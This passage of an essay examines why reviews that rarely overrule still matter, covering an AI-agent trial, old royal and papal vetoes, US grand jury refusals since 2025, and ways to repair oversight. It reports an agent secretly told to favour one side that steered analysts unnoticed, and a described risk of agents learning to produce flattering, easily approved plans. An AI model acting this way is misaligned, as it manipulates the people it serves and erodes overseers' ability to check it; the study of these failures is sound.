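Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that the agent had been told which side to take. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

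The analysts weren't necessarily deceiving themselves. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and someone who accepts a colleague's good argument can fairly call the conclusion their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

The difference hardly matters to the cooperative's board. It hired an expert to get an independent view, and the signed report looks the same whether or not it contains one. The board can't find out by asking the analyst, either. Turner takes the result as a reason to doubt that people can disclose how much an AI influenced their work.

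The trial has several limits. The agent was told to argue for one side, while an ordinary agent might explain both. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of experience. The data were synthetic, and no real farmer depended on the answer. The researchers registered their plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started. The trial also tested only one task, so the 86% may not apply to an expert working on a subject they have studied for years.

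Even when the researchers assigned the agent no side, it still wasn't neutral, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. Experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far analysts followed the agent, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But the trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect of experience.

If both options are defensible, following the agent in one analysis may do no harm, but it becomes a problem when many analysts use the same agent. Two analysts who each make the four technical decisions at random will make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If each has an 86% chance of following the same agent on each decision, this rises to about 33%. A board that hires a second analyst to check the first would see this agreement as confirmation, although most of it came from the agent. Herdağdelen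 and colleagues worry that this could also affect AI safety research, because researchers would be relying on AI agents' judgment about how to study those agents.

### When human review helps the work

Working with the agent seems to have improved the technical quality of the analyses. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The coin flips decided only which options the agent favoured, not who used it, so the people who worked without AI may have differed in other ways. Even so, the gap is large, and a board might reasonably accept an agent's preferences in return for far fewer mistakes.

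*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports less favourable results. Twenty professionals with different levels of data science skill took a hiring test from a large American company, using the same AI agent and thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and they finished less of the test.

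An employer who counts completed tasks would therefore rate the careful experts below people who handed in more work, some of it wrong. With only 20 participants, the study can't show how large this effect is, but it suggests why expert review can disappear at a company that never decided to end it.

More scrutiny doesn't automatically produce better work, either. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI that read medical images better than two thirds of the radiologists in the study. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average, because they often overruled it when it was confident. A less accurate reviewer who changes a strong agent's work too freely will lower its accuracy towards their own. Iqbal's experts did better because they looked for particular faults in the agent's work rather than preferring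 their own answer whenever they disagreed with it.

### Deciding before the agent does

KIberblick suggests that people write down which way they lean before they ask the agent, then ask it for the best argument against that view. The trial gives some support to writing down a view first. When the agent opposed a side that analysts had already taken, they followed it 60% of the time, compared with 86% across all decisions. But people who take a side early may already be surer of themselves, so the practice might help others less. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment answered before they saw the AI's advice, and many still gave up correct answers.

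Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask for the analyst's view first, or make the best case for every option. Turner would use a file of standing instructions to make the agent point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. This would have helped most in the 39% of decisions where the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But it takes time, and an analyst who gets an explanation for every minor choice might skim them as programmers skim permission prompts.

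Analysts can also settle the important choices in their first instructions. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examined how an agent's analysis changed when the framing of a question agreed or disagreed with the model's prior beliefs. With neutral instructions, one model, GLM-5.2, reached a given conclusion at rates 88 percentage points apart under the two framings. The gap fell to 72 points when the researchers specified which effect they wanted to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified the variables that could distort the estimate. Together, the two instructions removed more than a third of the gap, but an analyst who knew enough to give them would still have had to check the agent's choices.

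## Old vetoes that went unused, and what happened when they were used

A programmer can lose the habit of refusing an agent's commands within an afternoon. Other rights of refusal have gone unused for decades or even centuries but are still legally valid. If the holder of such a *dormant veto* finally wants to stop a proposal, the veto may no longer work.

Some of the best-known dormant vetoes belonged to monarchs. These vetoes fell out of use mainly because people stopped accepting that a hereditary ruler should overrule an elected parliament or a church. They therefore help show whether a power survives disuse, but not why better-informed proposers tend to get their way. American grand juries, which hear only the prosecutor's side, are much more like the other reviewers described above. For decades they almost never refused a charge, but in 2025 they began to do so repeatedly.

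### The British royal assent

A bill that passes the British Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents to it. Queen Anne was the last to refuse, in March 1708. The bill would have set up a militia in Scotland, and her ministers turned against it when they heard that a French fleet was bringing the exiled claimant to her throne there, so even this refusal did not overrule the government. Her predecessor, William III, had refused several bills in the 1690s.

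The veto was still conceivable two centuries later. In 1913 and 1914, Conservatives who feared a civil war in Ireland urged George V to refuse the Irish home rule bill. He seriously considered it, but gave his assent in September 1914. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had refused, and no British monarch has tested the power since. Rulers of three other countries have tested their own vetoes.

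### An emperor's objection to a pope

For centuries, the Catholic rulers of Austria, France and Spain each claimed a right to exclude one candidate when the cardinals elected a pope. A friendly cardinal would announce the ruler's objection during the election. The Church never formally granted this right, but cardinals usually respected it. The last ruler to exclude a candidate had been the king of Spain in 1831.

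In August 1903, Cardinal Jan Puzyna announced that Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary objected to electing Mariano Rampolla as pope. The Austrians considered Rampolla too friendly to France. His support held at about 30 votes right afterwards, but he needed 42, and Giuseppe Sarto was already gaining on him. Sarto won two days later and became Pope Pius X.

The emperor got what he wanted, though nobody had used the veto successfully for 72 years. We can't tell whether Rampolla would have lost without it. Pius X, who may have owed his election to the veto, abolished it within six months. In January 1904 he forbade cardinals to convey any such objection again, on pain of excommunication.

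### Two rulers who would not sign

In March 1990 the Belgian parliament voted to allow abortion in some circumstances. King Baudouin, a devout Catholic, wrote to the prime minister that he could not in good conscience sign the law, and asked the government to find a solution that would not obstruct parliament. The ministers declared him unable to reign, using a clause of the constitution meant for situations such as a king's serious illness. They took over his powers and signed the law themselves, and parliament restored him within two days.

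Belgium kept the rule that the king must sign laws, but the episode showed that his refusal would not stop a law. In 2014 Baudouin's nephew, King Philippe, signed a law extending euthanasia to children, though opponents had pleaded with him to refuse.

Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg announced in December 2008 that he would not sign a law permitting euthanasia. At the time, the constitution required him both to approve laws and to *promulgate* them, or formally declare them in force. The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, also opposed the law, but he thought a law had to take effect once parliament had voted for it. By March 2009 parliament had amended the constitution to remove the need for the Grand Duke's approval, leaving him only the duty to promulgate. The euthanasia law took effect the same month.

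Neither ruler misunderstood the law in question or claimed to know more or less about it than parliament did. The dispute was about authority, as Juncker's position best shows. He agreed with the Grand Duke about euthanasia but still helped take away his veto, because he didn't think a monarch should have the last word.

### How a legal power becomes unusable

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls this kind of decline *atrophy* in *The Atrophy of Constitutional Powers* (2012). A power can remain in law after politicians and the public come to see its use as illegitimate. The rule that makes its use illegitimate is often a *convention*, which *Conventions in Court* (Vermeule, 2013) defines as an unwritten but obligatory constitutional norm. In Britain, for example, a convention forbids the monarch to refuse a bill, although the law allows it.

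Judges in Britain and the Commonwealth recognise conventions but do not enforce them, and Vermeule recommends that American courts do the same. If a British monarch refused a bill, a court could acknowledge that this broke a convention, but it would not order the monarch to sign. Politicians would have to respond, as they did in Belgium and Luxembourg. How quickly and in what way they responded would depend on the tools they had. The Belgian ministers had a clause they could stretch, while Luxembourg's parliament could change the constitution in a few months.

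Long disuse alone doesn't create a convention against using a power. The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings proposed three tests for identifying a convention: whether there are precedents for it, whether the people involved believed a rule bound them, and whether there is a good reason for the rule. The rule that the monarch doesn't refuse royal assent passes all three today. A power that nobody has needed for a long time might pass only the first, in which case its holder could use it again without breaking any rule.

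American lawyers sometimes argue for a harsher principle, that a government loses a power it doesn't exercise. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Two Edges of Tradition* calls this "use it or lose it". By this reasoning, a veto could lapse through disuse even if everybody still considers it legitimate.

A veto can also outlive its legal basis. Congress used to write laws that let it cancel certain executive decisions without passing a new law, until the Supreme Court ruled this *legislative veto* unconstitutional in 1983. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025), Congress had failed to use the veto effectively before the ruling, yet the practice never really disappeared afterwards. Congress lost the formal authority but kept some real authority, the reverse of what happened to the British monarch. An agency that depends on a committee for next year's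 budget has good reason to respect its objections, even if they aren't legally binding.

### When a promise not to refuse breaks down

Some veto holders choose not to use their veto because they expect to gain from restraint. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) models a boss who can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The boss can't give up this right by contract, but can informally promise to approve whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate then searches harder for projects, because any project they like will go ahead. If the boss breaks the promise, the subordinate stops believing it and makes less effort from then on.

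Let D be the boss's average payoff per period while the promise holds, and C the average payoff after it has broken down. Suppose the subordinate proposes a project that would cost the boss L. By approving it, the boss loses L now but gains D − C in every later period. If r is the interest rate per period, those future gains are worth (D − C)/r today, so the boss keeps the promise only if

(D − C)/r > L

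For example, suppose the subordinate finds a project in 80% of periods if the boss approves everything, but in 72% if the boss approves only the good ones. Suppose also that 90% of projects are good, each good project earns the boss 10, and the interest rate is 5% per period.

| Loss from a bad project (L) | Average payoff with the promise (D) | Average payoff without it (C) | Value of future cooperation | Boss's choice |
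|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.04 | 6.48 | 11.2 | Approve |
| 7 | 6.64 | 6.48 | 3.2 | Refuse |

In both rows the boss earns more on average by approving everything. But when a bad project costs 7, refusing it saves more than future cooperation is worth, so the boss would break the promise the first time such a project came up. A subordinate who knows these figures won't believe the promise. Whether the arrangement can last depends on the worst proposal the boss might see as well as the average one.

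Refusing also makes more sense when proposals are rare. If a monarch receives 40 bills a year and discounts the future at 5% a year, the discount rate per bill is only about 0.12%. Refusing would then be worthwhile only if the bill did over 800 times as much harm as cooperation is worth per bill. Papal elections are much rarer. The one before 1903 was in 1878, and over 25 years the same 5% compounds to about 240%. Staying silent would make sense for the emperor only if cooperation at each future election were worth at least 2.4 times the harm of a hostile pope. Franz Joseph was also 72, so he was unlikely to see many more elections.

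The model fits Baudouin and Henri less well. It does help to explain why they refused over abortion or euthanasia and not over a tax bill, since those were the laws they would have found hardest to sign. But someone who considers signing a grave wrong may refuse regardless of the effect on future cooperation. Baudouin even asked the government to find a way to enact the law without his signature, whereas the boss in the model wants to stop the project.

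Baker and colleagues also assume that the boss can't lose the right to refuse. Monarchs can lose that right, so refusing is riskier for them than the formula suggests. The Grand Duke lost his power to veto laws because he announced that he would use it.

### Grand juries before 2025

In the United States, the federal government can't try anyone for a serious crime unless a *grand jury* approves the charge or the defendant gives up this protection. A grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, and 12 of them must find probable cause to believe that the person committed the crime before they issue an *indictment*, the formal charge. If they refuse, lawyers call this a "no bill".

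The prosecutor has far more control over this review than the police officers in Utah had over their warrants. Grand jurors meet in secret and normally hear only the prosecutor and the prosecutor's witnesses. According to the watchdog group CREW, the prosecutor also acts as their legal adviser and drafts the indictment. Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries* puts a typical session at about four hours. Grand juries indicted nearly eight people per session in the 2024 fiscal year, or about one every half hour.

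Former New York chief judge Sol Wachtler said in 1985 that a prosecutor could get a grand jury to "indict a ham sandwich". Official figures are largely consistent with his claim.

| Period | Refusals to indict |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2010 | 11, reportedly |
| Fiscal year 2016 | 6 |
| Average for fiscal years 2007 to 2016 | 15 a year |
| July 2025 to October 2026 | At least 20 publicly known |

People often compare the old refusal counts with a misleading total. The 11 refusals in 2010 were reportedly out of about 162,000 cases, and Just Security's *Zero Evidence*, a tracker of failed investigations and prosecutions, compares the six refusals in 2016 with over 150,000 "criminal matters". Most of those matters can't have ended in a grand jury's decision, because grand juries indicted only about 55,000 people that year. The 2016 refusal rate was therefore closer to one in 9,000 than one in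 25,000. Refusals were still very rare, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the grand jury of those decades as a safeguard that had become a "procedural formality".

### The refusals since 2025

In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration sent immigration agents and troops into Los Angeles and then Washington, and prosecutors charged many people who protested or clashed with them. Grand juries in Los Angeles began refusing charges in July. By one count in Just Security, prosecutors there had filed at least 38 felony cases over the June protests and obtained only seven indictments, though some of the other cases may have failed for reasons other than a grand jury's refusal.

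In Washington, grand juries refused to indict at least seven times in five cases within a few weeks, Newsday reported that September. One of the defendants was Sidney Reid, who had been filming an immigration arrest and whom prosecutors accused of assaulting a federal officer. They failed three times to indict her for a felony. Another was Sean Dunn, who had thrown a sandwich at a federal agent. In a Lawfare article, a prosecutor and a public defender called these refusals unprecedented in their experience.

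Later refusals involved better-known people. In December 2025, two grand juries refused to indict Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, who had sued Donald Trump. In February 2026, a grand jury rejected charges against six Democratic members of Congress over a video telling soldiers they could refuse illegal orders.

By the end of August 2026, Just Security had counted at least 18 grand jury refusals to indict. Two more followed in Washington in the last week of October, bringing the total to at least 20 in about 16 months. In the first, a grand jury refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified about Trump's conduct during the 2021 attack on the Capitol (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026, *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson*). Three days later, a grand jury rejected a case against someone whom prosecutors accused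 of voting in two places (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment*).

At that pace, grand juries would refuse about 15 charges a year, the same as the average from 2007 to 2016. The comparison isn't fair because the older figures came from official records, while the new count includes only refusals that became public. The government no longer publishes the official number, so we don't know how much the national rate has risen. The evidence for a change comes mostly from particular courts and kinds of case. Seven refusals in one city within weeks would have been extraordinary in 2016, when the whole country had six in a year. The Washington Times (2026) reported that John E. Jones III, who was a federal judge for almost 20 years, could not remember a single refusal.

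### What jurors knew, and what they valued

Grand jurors deliberate in secret and give no reasons, so any explanation has to rely on indirect evidence. Prosecutors may be bringing weaker cases to jurors who are no stricter than before. Under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors should bring a charge only if the evidence will probably be enough to convict. Grand jurors apply a much lower standard, so a prosecutor who follows the manual should almost never fail to get an indictment. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) argues that the refusals are a striking sign that prosecutors are ignoring this rule in politically motivated cases.

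Some of the cases would probably never have reached a grand jury in earlier years. Prosecutors in Virginia reportedly found too little evidence to charge James, and the head of their office resigned, reportedly under pressure from the White House. His replacement, Lindsey Halligan, had been Trump's personal lawyer. She obtained a first indictment of James herself, but a judge threw it out because her appointment was unlawful. In Los Angeles, the US attorney reportedly overruled senior prosecutors and told staff to disregard the manual. Experienced prosecutors had been rejecting many cases before they reached a grand jury, which kept the rate at which grand juries refused to indict close to zero.

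Jurors in Washington and Los Angeles also knew things the prosecutor had not told them. They lived in cities full of federal agents and had seen the news. A video of Dunn throwing the sandwich had spread widely, so jurors needed no expertise to judge how serious it was. This put them in a better position than most of the reviewers described so far, who got almost all their evidence from the proposer.

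But knowledge can't fully explain the refusal to indict Dunn, because nobody disputed that he threw the sandwich. The jurors may have thought a felony charge was disproportionate, which is a judgment about values. Grand juries exist partly to make such judgments on behalf of the community. In the Hutchinson and double-voting cases, too few details are public to tell whether jurors doubted the evidence or disliked the prosecution.

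Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, blamed the jurors. According to Reader Supported News' *Grand Juries in DC Reject Wave of Charges Under Trump’s Crackdown*, she said that many of them lived in Georgetown or other "better areas" and suggested that they were out of touch with crime in the rest of the city. Politics may also have played a part, since about nine in ten Washington voters chose Trump's opponent in 2024. But grand juries in Chicago, Los Angeles and Virginia also refused charges, and Washington was heavily Democratic long before 2025 without any known run of refusals like this one.

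Later acquittals give some support to the grand jurors' decisions. Prosecutors went on to charge Reid and Dunn with misdemeanours, which don't require a grand jury, and trial juries acquitted both. These juries came from the same city and may have shared the grand jurors' politics, but they heard both sides and had to follow a judge's instructions on the law. The share of weak or improper cases that grand juries stop is still unknown. A Virginia grand jury approved two of three charges against the former FBI director James Comey, after prosecutors there had reportedly found the evidence insufficient. In Wyoming, judges dismissed nine indictments because the US attorney had told grand jurors that the defendants were "murderers" and that indicting "won't take long".

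Trust probably also mattered. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, told The Washington Times that the numbers suggested a breakdown in trust between grand jurors and prosecutors. She also thought the loss of experienced staff had made the Justice Department less competent. In September 2025, a Washington grand jury refused to indict Kevontae Stewart for carrying a gun, a case with no obvious political side. Jurors who have heard several weak cases from the same office may examine the next one more closely, even if it is ordinary.

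### Why this power had not atrophied

Grand juries had long approved nearly everything, but by Jennings's questions this was not a convention, because jurors did not believe that a binding rule forbade them to refuse. Judges tell new grand jurors that they are independent of the prosecutor. A former grand juror writing for Marquette University Law School remembers the group as dedicated to deciding whether the government had enough evidence to prosecute. A juror who sees the job that way can refuse a charge without feeling rebellious.

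Grand juries also change members constantly. Jurors serve for some months or a couple of years, so a habit of deference can't build up over decades in the same people, whereas a king inherits a family tradition of signing and will be judged by it. Prosecutors may have come to expect approval, but the jurors had never promised it. The power returned within weeks once jurors wanted to use it, which is a serious problem for the "use it or lose it" principle.

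The boss's promise in Baker and colleagues' model can't explain why grand juries used to approve so many indictments. A juror gains almost nothing from a good future relationship with the prosecutor, and so has little to lose by refusing. The low refusal rate must have had other causes, such as good cases, one-sided evidence or a lack of time.

A second version of the model, in which the boss can't judge a project until later, fits better. The boss must then approve all proposals or refuse them all. The subordinate can earn approval by proposing only projects that are good for the boss, and will do so as long as years of future approvals are worth more than getting one bad project approved. A career prosecutor, who needs grand juries every week, is in this position. A temporary appointee under orders to charge a particular person gains more from one indictment and loses less if grand juries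 stop trusting the office. Halligan presented the case against Comey by herself, days before the legal deadline for charging him.

In the model, trust can also collapse quickly. Suppose a justified indictment is worth 1 to the jurors and an unjustified one is worth −5. If 90% of charges are justified, approving all of them is worth an average of 0.4 per case. If only 80% are justified, the average is −0.2, and jurors who can't tell which charges are justified should refuse them all. The average turns negative below about 83%, so a modest decline in the quality of cases could lead jurors who had approved everything to refuse everything.

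Real grand juries did not go that far. They were indicting about 50,000 people a year before the refusals began, so the 20 known refusals are few, even if many others stayed secret. Jurors evidently could tell some weak cases from the rest, often because the defendant was famous or the events had happened in their own city. They would have much less to go on if prosecutors brought equally weak cases against unknown people for complicated frauds, so the revived veto may protect those people less than it protects well-known defendants.

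### Prosecutors who tried again

If a grand jury refuses to indict (a "no bill"), prosecutors may present the case to another grand jury. A weak case therefore needs only one approval, like a bad research protocol that a sponsor takes from board to board. In Chicago, a grand jury refused to indict six people who had protested outside an immigration detention centre. The second presentation ended early, and the prosecutor got an indictment on the third.

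The transcripts later showed that the prosecutor had obtained the indictment after personally vouching for the case, speaking to jurors outside the grand jury room, and excusing a juror who disagreed. One juror said they had heard the case the week before and thought it was worthless then too. When Judge April Perry ordered the government to hand over the unredacted transcripts, it dropped the felony charge, and in May 2026 it dismissed the rest. Over 1,000 other grand jury presentations in the district are now reportedly under review. The first grand jury's refusal did not stop the prosecution, but it made the later indictment look suspicious enough to check.

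After a federal grand jury in Washington refused to indict Stewart, prosecutors got an indictment from a local grand jury instead. A magistrate judge would not accept it, but James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal court, ruled that the city's special legal status allowed prosecutors to do this.

The government could work around these refusals, as the Belgian ministers did, but it could not remove the veto, as Luxembourg's parliament did. The grand jury is in the Constitution, and removing it would take two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Some courts have responded by making refusals harder to hide. Federal courts in Washington and northern Illinois now require prosecutors to tell a judge about every no bill, and the court in Massachusetts has proposed the same. Boasberg has also asked the leaders of grand juries to report refusals themselves, according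 to Raw Story.

In September 2026 CREW asked the committee that reviews the federal criminal procedure rules to consider a similar rule nationwide. It also recommended publishing anonymous figures on refusals to replace the statistics that ended in 2016. At present, someone may never learn that a grand jury has refused to indict them, even while prosecutors prepare to ask a second one.

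## Whether to keep, move or end a review that rarely overrules

Grand juries began refusing charges again after decades of approving nearly everything, so a low refusal rate isn't enough reason to abolish a review. But a review that stops nothing still takes time, and it can make others careless because they believe somebody is checking. The organisation responsible can repair such a review, move it to a point where reviewers can do more good, or end it.

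### When the machine is good but not perfect

Many researchers who study how people work with machines think supervision fails most when a machine is good but imperfect. People watch an unreliable machine closely, and a nearly perfect one hardly needs watching. A machine between the two is right so often that people stop paying attention, but it still makes enough errors to do harm. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems or followed faulty prompts about 55% of the time, although they had the information to catch the error.

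If a machine is wrong with probability p and its supervisor catches a share c of the errors, a share p(1 − c) of all cases goes wrong. The catch rates below are invented for illustration.

| Machine's error rate | Supervisor's catch rate | Errors that get through in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 5% | 20% | 40 |
| 1% | 0% | 10 |

Halving the machine's error rate doubles the harm here because the supervisor relaxes too much. But the best machine does the least harm, even though the supervisor catches none of its errors. Once a supervisor misses most errors, their checking can't get much worse, so further improvements in the machine nearly always reduce harm.

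The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, an AI agent that proposed 14% fewer dangerous commands would do less harm without review than the present agent does with it, provided its remaining mistakes were no worse. If programmers who review an agent catch that little, their organisation may protect people better by spending the review money on improving the agent.

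Another option is to give people whole parts of the job to decide, instead of having them watch a machine all day. In 2018 New Zealand's public accident insurer, the ACC, planned a system that would approve simple claims and pass complicated or incomplete ones to staff, but could never decline a claim. The insurer received about two million claims a year and accepted 96% of them, so staff could spend their time on the few that needed thought. The system might cost the insurer some money by approving a claim by mistake, but it could not hurt an injured person by wrongly refusing one. Cigna, by contrast, used software to pick out claims for refusal.

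The Swedish mammography trial and the experiments by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky support dividing the work between people and the machine. But this requires knowing which parts people do better, and those parts shrink as the machine improves. People who never see the automated part will also find it hard to take over if the machine fails.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green takes a harsher view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policy documents. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe. For example, under many policies the overseer is supposed to understand the algorithm. But in experiments Green cites, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at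 noticing its mistakes. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

In Detroit, police arrested a man because a facial recognition system had matched him wrongly. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an officer using it properly would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green thinks the people who chose the system should have been held responsible for the arrest.

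Green also finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling on risk scores. The court upheld a sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if scores aren't allowed to change any sentences, they can't improve sentencing, and there is no reason to use them.

Green claims that people usually make poor decisions when they override algorithms. That fits most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but not the child-welfare screeners who noticed faulty scores. The complaint about excuses doesn't depend on this claim. Even perfect reviewers would only correct a system's errors, and they could make it harder to argue that a government shouldn't use the system at all.

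Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights. It would then consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on *discretion*, i.e. on weighing the circumstances of each case.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
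| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to show by experiment that people can do their part, testing ordinary volunteers first and then the officials. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires this for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until they have published a report and the city council has voted.

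Poland's profiling system would probably have failed at the first step, because nobody had analysed what the people in each profile needed. But a city council reviewing a department's report also knows less than the department, and its review could become a formality too. The council has the advantage of judging one system instead of thousands of cases, and of doing so in public, where opponents can speak. It can't foresee whether a system will get worse later, so Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring.

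### Watching the system instead of each case

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers of oversight. In the first, people correct single outputs as they appear. In the second, people such as developers look for patterns across many cases and change the system. In the third, compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. Gaube and colleagues judge all three layers by how much they reduce harm, so a reviewer who never intervenes could still be effective.

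Problems that are invisible in the first layer can show up in the second. Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 2% to 4%. A doctor with 50 cases would get about two errors instead of one and would hardly notice. A group of hospitals with 5,000 cases would get about 200 instead of 100, a difference far too large to be chance.

However, the hospitals learn which answers were wrong only after some patients have suffered. Moving a review to this layer therefore suits mistakes that people can put right, but somebody has to stop a command beforehand if it would delete a company's only copy of its records. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) also treats auditing afterwards as one of three practices, alongside monitoring an agent as it works and steering it.

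### Building tools around the reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that supervising an AI wears down the skills and attention that supervision requires. They want developers to treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. A tired user approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer trains the agent to treat those approvals as success, the agent will learn to produce more such plans, which makes the next review even weaker. They present this loop as a risk and haven't observed all of it, but they cite evidence that users already prefer AI models that flatter them.

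Their remedies include regular breaks, practice without the AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. They expect some people to reply that better explanations would be enough. They partly agree that better tools would help, but answer that users rarely study the details and that a better screen alone can't fully cure the fatigue of approving things for hours.

The evidence for such remedies is limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) is a rare exception, a three-month study of people overseeing AI in their everyday jobs.

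### Planted errors at airports

Airports have used planted errors for years. Screeners, who check X-ray images of bags, see real bombs so rarely that they would otherwise get almost no feedback, and people tend to miss things they seldom see. With *threat image projection*, software adds an image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it planted the item. In the European Union, screeners who miss too many of these images must take extra training.

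In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The screeners' scores on these images predicted their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether such scores meant much.

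A fair score takes a lot of planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a *reliability* of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, if a score has consequences for somebody's job. A standard formula predicts the reliability r₂ of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

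r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 takes about 390. The software at this airport planted an item in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to check about 3,400 bags to see 100 planted items. If errors were planted at the same rate elsewhere, a programmer who approves hundreds of commands a day could see 100 within weeks, while an ethics board that reviewed 18 new studies a month would need about 16 years. Planted errors can therefore measure individual reviewers well only when the reviewers make many small decisions. For rarer decisions, testers could pool the results of many boards to judge the system as a whole.

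The planted images aren't always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images from their own airport, and 34% were rated flawed or unrealistic. The share was 65% when the software put the item among loose things in a tray, compared with 8% when it put the item in a bag. For example, a gun lying on top of a small purse is easy to spot, and a terrorist wouldn't leave it there.

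Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the planted items, compared with 13.6% for the programmers who tested Claude Code. Some of the gap may be because the fakes were easy to spot. But screeners also have special training, know that planted items will appear, and learn at once when they are right. Neither airport study compared screeners with and without planted images, so we don't know how much the images improve detection. Mitchell and colleagues add that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results for other purposes.

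### Other ways to repair a review

Making reviewers *answer first* didn't help the doctors who listened to heart sounds, but Green cites two earlier experiments in which it improved results. It also records what reviewers thought before they saw the machine's answer, so an employer could count how often they privately disagreed and then signed anyway. But reviewers have to do the whole task themselves, which removes most of the time saved. Doing this for one case in ten would take less time and still give them some practice.

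*Fewer and larger decisions* should help because attention fades quickly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on security, describes a study of airport screeners with a high workload, whose performance started to decline after ten minutes. At first they detected only 2% fewer planted items, but then the decline became steeper. Users of Claude Code also rejected whole plans far more often than single commands. But grouping decisions helps only if reviewers can spend the time it saves on the larger decisions. Cigna's doctors reviewed claims in batches and spent 1.2 seconds on each one.

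A *separate source of information* lets reviewers notice what the proposer left out. The Coast ethics board could have learned from a public database that the FDA had never cleared the fake device. Many of the grand jurors who refused charges had seen the events on the news. Neither example is a controlled test, and most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm despite having information it lacked. Extra information probably helps more when reviewers can use it to check a particular claim than when it only gives them more to read.

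A *paid opponent*, whose job is to argue against proposals, could help reviewers decide where to look. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposals are bad, and the opponent challenges 50, including six of the bad ones. Then 12% of the challenged proposals are bad, compared with 1% of all proposals. In the earlier example of when to check, a check was worthwhile only if more than 2% of proposals were bad. The reviewer should therefore read the 50 challenged proposals, even though checking all 1,000 would not be worthwhile.

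The opponent's pay needs care. An opponent who earns a fee for each challenge will challenge everything, while one who earns a bonus only for successful challenges will lose interest as errors become rare, unless the employer plants some errors. These numbers only illustrate the idea, and only an experiment comparing reviews with and without an opponent would show whether the challenges are any good.

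*Protection for people who refuse* addresses a different problem, since a reviewer may know that a proposal is bad and still approve it. Suppose a reviewer suffers a personal cost a after approving a bad proposal and r after refusing a good one. A selfish reviewer refuses only if the chance that the proposal is bad is greater than

r / (a + r)

If a mistaken refusal hurts the reviewer nine times as much as a mistaken approval, the reviewer has to be 90% sure that approving would be a mistake before refusing. But mistaken approvals may do the employer nine times as much harm as mistaken refusals, in which case the reviewer should refuse whenever the chance that approving would be a mistake is above 10%.

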